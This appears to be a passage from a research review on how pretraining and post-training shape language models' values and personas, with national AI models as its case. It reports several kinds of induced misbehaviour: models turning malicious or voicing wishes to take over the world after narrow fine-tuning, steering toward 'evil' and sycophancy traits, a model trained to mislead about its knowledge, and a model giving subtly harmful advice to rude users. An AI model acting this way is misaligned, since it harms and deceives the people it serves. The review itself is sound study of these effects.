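"Near" means within the 95 per cent confidence interval of that extreme point, so a drift time of 0.09 means that the share had come near its extreme after 9 per cent of training.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on two popular datasets. They used about 256,000 English examples from WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples of everyday tasks, generated by an older OpenAI model. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them particular values.

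The two sets still had very different effects. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. In both cases the model moved towards the stances in its training examples. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72 per cent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. A team that chooses a general instruction set is therefore also choosing the opinions its model is trained on, even if it has not checked them.

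"Early in training" here means after nearly 70,000 examples, which is 9 per cent of the WildChat training at the batch size Bhatia and colleagues used. They saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps, or 64,000 examples, so the change may have happened much sooner. The study therefore can't show whether a set as small as LIMA's 1,000 examples would have been enough. Bhatia and colleagues also started from finished base models, so when they call SFT the "dominant driver" of values, they are comparing it with preference optimisation, not with pretraining.

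### Is a neutral answer a value or a format?

Bhatia and colleagues sorted 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62 per cent were refusals of some kind, while the other 38 per cent discussed the issue in a balanced way. Llama may therefore have learned to avoid certain questions, which is closer to learning a format than a moderate opinion about immigration.

One way to check whether fine-tuning has changed a model's lean is to compare only the answers that take a side. Suppose, as an invented example, that a base model's answers are 40 per cent supportive, 20 per cent opposed and 40 per cent neutral, and that after fine-tuning the figures are 20, 10 and 70. Support is still twice as common as opposition, so the model takes sides less often but its lean hasn't changed. If the figures after fine-tuning were 10, 20 and 70 instead, the neutral share would have risen by the same amount,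 but the lean would have reversed.

The neutral share can also stay stable while the model's answers change. Base models often produce off-topic text, which GPT-4o could reasonably label neutral because it expresses no position. If fine-tuning on Alpaca replaced some of this text with balanced answers, the neutral share would barely move even though the model had begun to express a view.

Whether a refusal reflects a change in format or in values may not matter much to users, because it is still the default answer they get. If Ukraine's national model refused to say which country Crimea belongs to, the ministry would be unlikely to accept that only the format had changed. Treating abortion as a question with two reasonable sides is also a position, and many people on both sides reject it.

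### Why ordinary preference data changes little

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of responses. They compared three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a reward model and penalises moving too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model but still measures each change against the SFT model. SimPO drops that comparison and only requires the preferred response to be more probable than the rejected one by a set margin.

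Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization caused "minimal to no" change in values. That fits the results on abortion, where the smaller Llama's share of supportive answers rose by 0.05 to 0.11 on UltraFeedback. On climate change, the share rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, which is smaller than the largest SFT effect but not negligible.

Their explanation for the small changes is that the two responses in a pair usually take nearly the same stance. They differ in length, tone or style, so that is what the model learns. The formula for DPO shows why this matters. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, training reduces

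loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the SFT model, β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when w becomes more probable relative to l. If both responses defend the same view of abortion, a general shift towards that view raises both terms and largely cancels out.

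To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made pairs of responses that did disagree. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had a large Qwen model write one response in favour of a position and one against it. They then trained once with the supportive responses preferred and once with the opposing responses preferred. The table shows how much the share of the preferred stance changed in the smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat.

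| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO could turn the same neutral model into a supporter or an opponent of abortion. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO shifts a model only partially when the preferred stance was rare after SFT, which may be true of immigration. But on abortion the preferred stance rose by 0.90, which leaves almost no room for any other stance and shows that the default set by SFT can be fragile.

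The table is less useful for comparing the algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each one, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. A higher learning rate makes larger changes at each step, so part of DPO's advantage may come from its learning rate rather than its formula. However, they found that PPO changed values more when they weakened its penalty for diverging from the SFT model.

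On family values, DPO raised the supportive share by 0.21 when the preferred responses were supportive, but also by 0.18 when they were opposed. This is probably because GPT-4o was instructed to judge only whether an answer supported "family and relationship values". That description could fit both the supportive responses, which favoured diverse and non-traditional families, and the opposing ones, which favoured traditional families. A conservative government might see a large change in the model's answers that this measure would miss.

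### What was there before fine-tuning?

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that one kind of bias comes from post-training rather than pretraining. They compared the base and chat versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese developers. Each model read invented disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably.

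The clearest case was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On a log-odds scale where 0 means no preference, the base version scored −0.15 for China and the chat version +2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. After post-training, the three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, while the fourth, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly away. The pattern is mainly in the direction of change, since only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

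Qwen's result is good evidence against the idea that Chinese pretraining text must produce a pro-China model, because the base version almost always answered in the requested format. The evidence that base models in general are neutral is weaker. Mistral's base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.04 per cent, so its score means very little. Bladon and Bent also count scores down to −0.73 as near neutral, although −0.73 corresponds to odds of about two to one against China. They accept that base models may have biases their questions didn't reveal.

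Other researchers do find evidence of pretraining's influence. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated the political stances in the training data of open models and compared them with the models' behaviour. The two correlated strongly in most of the base models, and the correlation persisted through post-training. It doesn't show which text caused the behaviour, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that base models have no political lean.

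*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) suggests that both stages contribute. It measured total bias at 17.8 per cent in a pretrained model, 35.8 per cent after SFT, 46.2 per cent after DPO and 51.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. The bias it classifies as deep stayed close to its pretrained level of 9.8 per cent, while the shallow bias kept growing. If values behave the same way, preference optimisation may add more to a default than the immigration results imply.

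Post-training can change which country a model resembles. An older study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), compared models' answer probabilities with opinion surveys from many countries. All the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before alignment, and more with Americans afterwards. A base model that doesn't follow the question may spread its probability evenly across the answers, which makes it look closest to whichever population is most divided. The result before alignment therefore doesn't establish that pretraining gave the models Nigerian values.

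### How fine-tuning narrows the range of answers

The spread of a model's answers is also part of its default, and SFT seems to reduce it. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Rojin Ziaei followed one model from pretraining to finished assistant and measured its dispersion ratio, the spread of its answers relative to the spread of human answers. The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which the American institute AI2 turned into the assistant Tulu 3. AI2 released a copy from each stage of post-training.

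Ziaei used 10,000 answers that people in 12 countries gave to the World Values Survey (WVS). For each answer, Ziaei gave the model a description of the respondent in about 60 words and asked it to predict that person's answer as a number. The descriptions included age, sex, country and religion, and how traditional and trusting the person was. The six test questions covered the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, homosexuality, and whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife.

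The Western countries in the table are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The last row is for the preference-optimised copy after Ziaei trained it further on survey answers.

| Stage | Exact matches | Dispersion ratio, all countries | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
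| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference optimisation | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| After training on the WVS | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

SFT halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. It also opened a large gap between Western and other countries, which was absent in the base model. The later stages of AI2's training barely changed either result. Ziaei calls the loss of spread "consensus collapse" because the model comes to represent the people of a country as nearly all agreeing.

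But the spread in the base model's answers may not have been very useful. The base model and the three Tulu copies all did slightly worse than always choosing the most common answer to each question, which would have produced 52.6 per cent exact matches without using any information about the respondent.

Ziaei also estimated the spread in answers from an ideal predictor that knew only the description and gave its average expectation for each person. The ratio was about 0.31, because people with the same description often disagree. The base model's answers varied four times as much. This variation didn't come from random sampling, because the model always gave its most probable answer. The model was probably exaggerating differences between the descriptions, or reacting to irrelevant details in them. Ziaei accepts that some of the spread is noise.

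Noise doesn't easily explain why SFT removed so much more of the spread outside the West. Ziaei suggests that these countries are less well represented in the pretraining text, but did not measure this. The gap also doesn't appear in every model. In Qwen 3.5 9B it was at most 0.08 before any survey training, compared with 0.20 or more in every other assistant Ziaei tested.

The prompts limit what the study can show about national models. All of them were in English and told the model whom to imitate, so the results concern simulated respondents rather than value defaults. The base model received plain text to complete, while the assistants received a chat prompt with more instructions. Some of the fall from 1.22 to 0.59 could come from that difference.

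### Training on the survey itself

Ziaei tried to give Tulu 3 local values by training it directly on a country's survey answers, using DPO and 100,000 pairs from 15 other WVS questions. In each pair, the preferred response was a respondent's answer and the rejected response was a different answer to the same question, normally from another respondent.

Accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, the best result in the study, and the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and human answers fell from 0.69 to 0.55. The dispersion ratio also fell, from 0.64 to 0.50. It was 0.87 for the United Kingdom but only 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria. An ideal predictor given the same descriptions would have a much higher ratio for Nigeria, so the model missed differences between Nigerians that it had enough information to predict. Sampling answers more randomly did not restore the spread.

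Part of the problem is that training a model to match individuals' answers encourages it to give everyone with the same description the majority's answer, even if the survey data contains the minority's answers too. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain description answer 1 and 40 per cent answer 4. A model that reproduces this split will match a randomly chosen person from this group 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, whereas a model that always answers 1 will match 60 per cent of the time.

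The training method affects how far the dispersion ratio falls. Ordinary SFT on the survey raised the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B from 38.4 to 52.9 per cent and lowered its dispersion ratio only from 0.73 to 0.68, with no gap between Western and other countries. Ziaei used reinforcement learning to reward answers according to how common they were, so always giving the most common answer earned the highest reward, and the ratio fell to 0.21.

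A narrow range of answers isn't always a fault in an assistant. When asked about wife-beating, the survey-trained Tulu model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. This is wrong as a simulation of Kenya, where the average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10, but it is the advice most people would want a Kenyan user to get. On confidence in the government or the role of religion, a country might prefer a model that recognises disagreement among its citizens. Before training on a survey, a team has to decide whether it wants the model to simulate the population accurately or to advise users well.

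### Cultural norms against personal preferences

Post-training doesn't push every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests models on social situations in which they must choose between following a local custom and allowing a person's conflicting preference. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest may be expected to wait for the host but want to start while the food is hot.

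The instruction-tuned Llama was much more likely than its base version to allow the personal preference, and the instruction-tuned Qwen was slightly more likely. DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the custom, Mistral more than DeepSeek. The instruction-tuned Mistral nearly always chose the custom, even when both people in the situation preferred to ignore it.

Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese but moved in opposite directions, so the direction of change doesn't follow the developer's nationality. It is therefore risky to assume that foreign post-training always makes a model more individualist. The results also suggest that Chiu and colleagues' finding of little cultural change in Llama 3 70B may depend on the questions they asked, although they tested a different version and size of Llama.

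The study is limited because its questions were in English and offered only two choices, most of the open models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o generated the personal preferences. As with Rozado's political tests, some of the apparent movement could also be a lean that the base models already had but that noise hid. Even so, Borah and colleagues give a country good reason to test the exact assistant it plans to build on.

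### Choosing between a base model and a finished assistant

A national team that starts from a base model, as the Polish team did with the 12-billion-parameter PLLuM, doesn't have to overwrite a foreign assistant's defaults. But if SFT sets the default, the team's instruction data matters more than the lack of earlier post-training. A Polish model trained on GPT-3.5's conversations would probably learn to avoid the topic of immigration, as GPT-3.5 does. The stances in PLLuM's model-generated examples are therefore worth checking, as well as the examples' quality.

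A team that starts from a finished assistant gets a skilled model with little effort but has to change the model's existing defaults. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods change such defaults. They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer.

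Liu and colleagues first used SFT to make 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic in their answers. A second round of SFT could bring any copy to an even balance, as long as between 40 and 60 per cent of the new examples gave the Democratic answer. DPO preserved more of the old lean. Balanced data left each copy close to where it had started, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to balance out. When the team also used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, some copies could not reach an even balance with any mixture of examples.

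This favours SFT on explicit value questions as the first step for a team such as the makers of the Taigi model, who built on Google's finished version of Gemma 3. Changing Gemma's values may be harder than changing the partisan copies' opinions was in the experiment, because those copies had learned their opinions in a single round of SFT, from the same kind of multiple-choice questions that Liu and colleagues then used to change them. Google's post-training is much larger and mixes several methods.

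SFT also made the models' answers more one-sided than the training data on the questions it covered. If 70 per cent of the examples in a corpus took one side, the model would take that side more than 70 per cent of the time. A government that wants its model to reflect a divided public therefore can't achieve this just by copying the public's proportions into the training set.

Preference data will do little to teach a model local values unless the responses in each pair take different positions, whichever model a country starts from. If every pair came from a model that gave the same opinion twice, PLLuM's annotators could carefully judge thousands of answers about abortion or the Church and still teach the model mostly about style. The team would need to write or generate responses that disagree, then ask annotators which position the national model should take by default.

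## Does post-training select a persona learned in pretraining?

Supervised fine-tuning can produce an assistant that avoids discussing immigration or one that supports it, depending on the training examples. The persona selection model is a theory of what such training changes. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set it out in February 2026 and credit earlier writers with the main idea. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, because simulating the speaker helps it predict the text. Post-training, they say, then brings out and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant.

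Zhou and colleagues left values out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the persona selection model includes preferences, beliefs and goals among the traits of the Assistant that post-training refines. If the persona selection model is right, a national team that fine-tunes a foreign model mostly changes which character answers and adds few new opinions. But "refines" could also cover selecting a character and then altering it a good deal.

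### Evidence for the persona selection model

The most striking evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that this training raises the probability of a character who would slip security holes into someone's program, and such a character is more likely to be malicious in other ways. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century.

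Results with different prompts support this explanation. If the user in the training data explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious, presumably because a helpful character would also write it on request. The same could happen in local fine-tuning. Suppose a Polish team writes thousands of answers that disapprove of divorce, but begins every prompt with "Answer as a Catholic from Kraków". The answers would then be evidence of an assistant that follows instructions, and training on them might barely change its default views. By this reasoning, the team should leave the nationality out of its prompts, although the coding experiments are only indirect evidence for that.

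Training a model on statements about itself can also change its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of German responses. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. News reports about Siaivo, Ukraine's planned national model, could have a similar effect if they ended up in its training data, since at least one headline already describes what it will know about Crimea.

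The evidence from models' ordinary behaviour is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the human characters in pretraining text. But a model might also write "our ancestors" if it only copied common phrases, without simulating anyone.

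Many of the internal features of models represent similar concepts before and after post-training. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a feature that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour caused by narrow training, and the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be skewed towards their own view, because inherited features may be easier to interpret with current methods than new ones are.

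### How much of a model's behaviour a persona explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. At one extreme, the model simulates the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so understanding the character would be enough to understand the whole system. At the other, the model has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters.

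They illustrate this with a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a character who lies, or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the model misleads the user although no character is lying. A national model could similarly answer questions about the Church as a Polish character and everything else as the original foreign assistant. A survey with many questions on religion would then make the model seem to have a local persona, though most users would rarely encounter it.

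One of their own experiments is hard to explain if a model's preferences belong only to the character it is playing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message instead of replying as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences may have leaked into everything the model writes, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Anthropic has not released the base model.

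The theory is also difficult to refute. Assistants sometimes make mistakes that few people would, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is trying to simulate a competent character but lacks the ability to do it well. That is plausible, but if the theory can explain unhumanlike behaviour this way, it doesn't rule out very much.

### When persona vectors appear

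If post-training selects a persona, the base model must already represent its traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this with persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. Their main model was OLMo-3-7B, because its developers released copies from throughout pretraining. The researchers extracted vectors from 17 of these copies.

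To extract the vector for evil, they had the model continue short texts about a man called Alex. One version introduces him as someone who wants to cause harm, and the other as someone with strong ethics. Both then begin a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the team kept only those that passed a threshold on both. They averaged the model's activations at one layer over each set of continuations and subtracted one average from the other:

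v = average activation for the evil Alex − average activation for the ethical Alex

They then tested the vector by activation steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model writes about new situations with no description of Alex:

h → h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation at that layer, μ is the typical length of such activations, and c sets the strength of the push. For three of the four traits, c was 0.5 in OLMo's base copies, so the push was large, at half the length of a typical activation.

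The team could first extract the vectors after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or some 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens. Extraction failed on earlier copies of the model because their writing was too incoherent or didn't express the traits, so the model may have begun to represent them sooner. The evil vector was close to full strength almost as soon as the team could extract it, whereas the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

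Without steering, the finished base model's continuations averaged 1.6 out of 100 for evil. The vector added 12.8 points on average, ranging from 6.7 for stories to 21.5 for dialogue. Steering made some continuations extremely malicious and left others harmless. The increase for sycophancy reached 42.5 points. Random directions of the same length, and vectors calculated after shuffling the labels, had much smaller effects.

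Vectors from the base model also worked on the finished assistant, even when they came from early in pretraining. This result is the most relevant to the persona selection model, because post-training evidently hadn't replaced the base model's directions with unrelated ones. Preference optimisation did most to weaken the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. That fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation of when preference data matters, since safety data usually contrasts a harmful response with a harmless one.

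Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in a second model, the multilingual Apertus-8B, with one large exception. Evil vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Even in OLMo, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. So the representation of a trait keeps changing long after it first appears.

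The paper concludes that pretraining "sets the persona" and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. But the experiments show only that an assistant still responds to directions it inherited from pretraining. They don't show that fine-tuning gave the assistant its usual character by moving it along those directions. Fine-tuning might have moved it along others that nobody has looked for.

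### What models pick up from characters in stories

Fine-tuning can change an assistant's behaviour even when the training data contains no assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic third-person stories about people, then tested them in ordinary conversations. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about someone giving advice, including 100 in which the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the Assistant gave subtly harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A copy trained only on stories without harmful advice gave such advice to rude users 0.9 per cent of the time.

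Models can also pick up preferences that no character states. The team fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, on stories in which a helper gives equally good advice about spreadsheets and emotional problems, but whose body language suggests that he or she enjoys one and dislikes the other. When asked to choose between two such tasks, the model picked spreadsheets 66 per cent of the time if the helpers had seemed to like them, 43 per cent if their body language had been neutral and 16 per cent if they had seemed to dislike them. The model trained on helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets also developed a stronger preference for logic puzzles, which were not in the stories.

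The Assistant is more likely to adopt the habits of characters who resemble it, which *Story Imprinting* calls the affinity effect. In another set of stories, helpful characters who were told not to do something began to talk about bees, while dismissive characters began to talk about crows. Swapping the animals controlled for one being easier to learn. The Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, the pattern reversed, because the model had learned both habits and attached each to a kind of character.

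The effect extends to social status, which is more surprising. The team wrote stories whose characters were the same except for a university named on a cup or sweatshirt. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters linked to universities such as Stanford and Harvard 49.6 per cent of the time, against 21.7 per cent for characters linked to less prestigious universities. In a related experiment, characters argued about whether to put future generations or people alive today first. When the elite characters favoured future generations, 54.8 per cent of the model's free-form answers did too, compared with 21.1 per cent when the elite characters favoured people alive today.

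A second test of the same belief is harder to interpret. When asked to choose between charities, GPT-4.1 picked the future-focused one 16.3 per cent of the time before any training, and 69.2 per cent of the time after training on stories that assigned the two positions to universities at random. This rise of 52.9 points is larger than the 27-point difference that the universities made. Training on thousands of balanced arguments about a moral question can apparently change a model's answer substantially, for reasons that the experiment doesn't identify.

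These results suggest that local fiction and news could change an assistant's values, but unevenly. Polish novels contain priests, farmers, dissidents and criminals, and the Assistant probably resembles few of them. A patient doctor in a novel, or an expert who explains a new law in a newspaper, would have more influence. If the effect of elite universities also holds for Polish or Taiwanese institutions, a national text collection would bring a model closer to the country's educated professionals than to its general population. To predict the result, a team would need to know who expresses each opinion in its text as well as how often the opinion appears. Screening for stated opinions would miss anything a story conveys through tone or body language.

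All this is inferred from short, artificial stories. Most of the training presented each story as the Assistant's answer to a request for one, whereas continued pretraining uses plain text. The affinity effect also appeared in a base model trained directly on the stories, but it was substantially weaker when the team mixed them with ordinary pretraining text. A few novels in a much larger text collection might have no measurable effect.

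### Putting the intended persona into pretraining

A developer who doubts that the pretraining text contains the right character can add it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, using a constitution that lists values and rules for an assistant. They had a Qwen model add short first-person comments to about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, one per document. Each comment reacted to the text in line with the constitution. The comments came to 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55 per cent of the training data. A special marker before each comment signalled a change of speaker.

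One group of models had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and another had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some never. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's replies also followed the constitution. The models that were never trained on the comments therefore show the effect of post-training alone.

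The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the constitution and on moral dilemmas that often included a risky option, such as one involving deception. The table gives the percentage-point advantage of models trained on the comments throughout pretraining over models never trained on them.

| Test | 3B model, before post-training | 3B model, after post-training | 1.7B model, after post-training |
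|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the constitution | 2.8 | 11.5 | 11 |
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | 2.8 | 18.2 | 2.2 |

After post-training, the larger model answered 66.7 per cent of the constitution questions correctly if its training data had included the comments from the start, and 55.2 per cent if it had not. Before post-training the two were almost level, and the small difference could easily be chance. So pretraining had prepared the model to adopt the persona, but the persona became its default only after post-training, which is roughly what the persona selection model predicts.

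The extra benefit on the dilemmas also required fine-tuning data that expressed the constitution's values. It disappeared when the team fine-tuned on the original replies to the same prompts, which did not express them. The team calls the link between the assistant and the earlier character "persona binding". This link was not especially robust. Further training on chemistry texts weakened the values of every model, although those trained on the comments from the start stayed ahead.

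Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining made the models better at resisting attempts to elicit harmful answers, but hardly changed their values. Models trained on them from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the others favoured learning and creativity. The contrast resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that a new final layer could stop harmful responses. A model can apparently learn to refuse late in training, but changing its broader priorities may take longer.

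Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. The models that never read the comments had still read plenty of ordinary text about truth and justice, so those values weren't missing. Their post-training also used mostly general requests, with one in ten about safety, and no preference optimisation. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, preference pairs that disagreed about abortion moved a model almost completely to either side. A plausible way to reconcile the two studies is that post-training can easily reverse a position it targets, but can less easily change a model's priorities on subjects it doesn't cover.

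The result gives national programmes a reason to care about early training, which countries that start from a foreign model don't control. Their continued pretraining comes late, as in the less successful version of this experiment. But it can involve far more text, as with PLLuM's 150 billion tokens, and it starts from much more capable models. The effect on dilemmas appeared only in the larger of the two small models tested here, so it is risky to predict from these results whether the effect would be stronger or weaker in a model with 12 or 27 billion parameters.

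### From a single trait to a country's values

None of these studies tests a national persona. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined four general traits, *Story Imprinting* dealt mainly with habits and task preferences, and Minder and colleagues used one constitution. The dispute about future generations and the ranking of 16 values come closest to national values. Both are evidence that training can change moral priorities, but neither involves the values of any country.

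Going from traits to countries is a large step. A trait such as sycophancy may correspond to one direction, so a developer can increase or decrease it. A value profile consists of positions on many questions, and countries combine these in different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pushing a model in a "traditional" direction with strength c moves its answer on divorce by 2c points and its answer on obedience by c points. No value of c matches a country that differs from the model's default by 1 point on divorce and 2 on obedience. The closest match, c = 0.8, moves divorce by 1.6 points and obedience by 0.8.

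More directions would help. The cultural map's two axes capture most of the variation between countries on its questions, so a few directions might reproduce many national averages if models represent values in a similar way. But one direction doesn't fully capture even a simple trait. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from descriptions, dialogues and stories, each pair had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the vectors brought out different kinds of evil. A vector for "Polish values" would probably depend even more on the texts researchers used to define it.

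A national average also doesn't correspond to any one person's values. If a country is split into two camps over divorce, a persona that always gives the average answer represents neither. In terms of the mixture of speakers that Kang and colleagues describe, a country is a weighted set of personas, and selecting one discards the rest.

An assistant needs a fairly consistent character, but the government has to decide which one. It could choose a character from one of the two camps, or one who knows both and explains them fairly. The second option is also a persona, and it may be easy to bring out because pretraining text includes plenty of writing by teachers and journalists who explain things that way.

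A more direct test would start with a base model and extract vectors for several kinds of speaker from one country, such as a devout pensioner and a secular student. Researchers could then fine-tune the model on data from that country and measure how much of the change in its activations lies along those vectors, compared with vectors for speakers from other countries. If most of the change lay elsewhere, it would be inaccurate to describe the training as selecting an existing national character.

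### Can training build a persona that the text lacks?

The rival view is that post-training can construct characters that weren't in the pretraining text. *Story Imprinting* offers perhaps the best evidence. A few thousand stories gave the Assistant a habit of starting to talk about bees when told not to do something, and the pretraining data very probably contained no type of helpful person who does this. The paper argues that such results complicate the persona selection model, since the stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant and the habits don't belong to any coherent persona. It describes the process as matching patterns between similar internal states.

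Marks and colleagues mention other evidence for new learning. Donoway and colleagues found that small pretrained models seemed to acquire the ability to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. In one study, features that existed only after post-training made up under 1 per cent of the total and often related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. Guo and colleagues, however, found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data. Marks and colleagues accept that models learn something new, but don't know whether it extends the Assistant or is a separate mechanism.

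The Assistant adopted the bee habit mainly from characters who already resembled it, and it stayed helpful and continued to identify itself as an AI. Training seems to have added something arbitrary to an existing type of character rather than built a new one from nothing. This is a weaker kind of construction than the rival view requires, but it is enough to make a strict version of selection implausible.

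National values are much less arbitrary than talking about bees. Millions of people hold them and many have written about them, so selecting a persona that holds them should be easier for a country with a large written record. Very few websites are in Hausa, so a model may not have learned a detailed character who shares Hausa speakers' outlook. Governments may also want combinations that few real writers have, such as an assistant that is firm about Crimea, traditional about the family and neutral between political parties. Training could add these positions to an existing helpful character one at a time, but the team would need examples for each, because no familiar type of person holds them all.

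## Can prompting or steering replace fine-tuning?

Cultural prompting and activation steering change a model's answers at run time without changing its weights, which takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. Both can shift the answers substantially, though sometimes in the wrong direction. Cultural prompting is also a useful test of what information a model already contains about a country, because naming the country in a prompt adds none.

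### Naming a country

Many later studies build on a test that Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) ran in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and compared the models' positions with those of 107 countries and territories. When the prompt did not mention a country, all five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on the map, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10.

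They then told each model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. This brought GPT-4o closer to 71 per cent of the countries, GPT-4 to 78 per cent and GPT-4-turbo to 81 per cent. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The share of countries a model moves closer to is a poor guide to how much closer it gets. GPT-3 moved closer to 80 per cent of them, but its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11.

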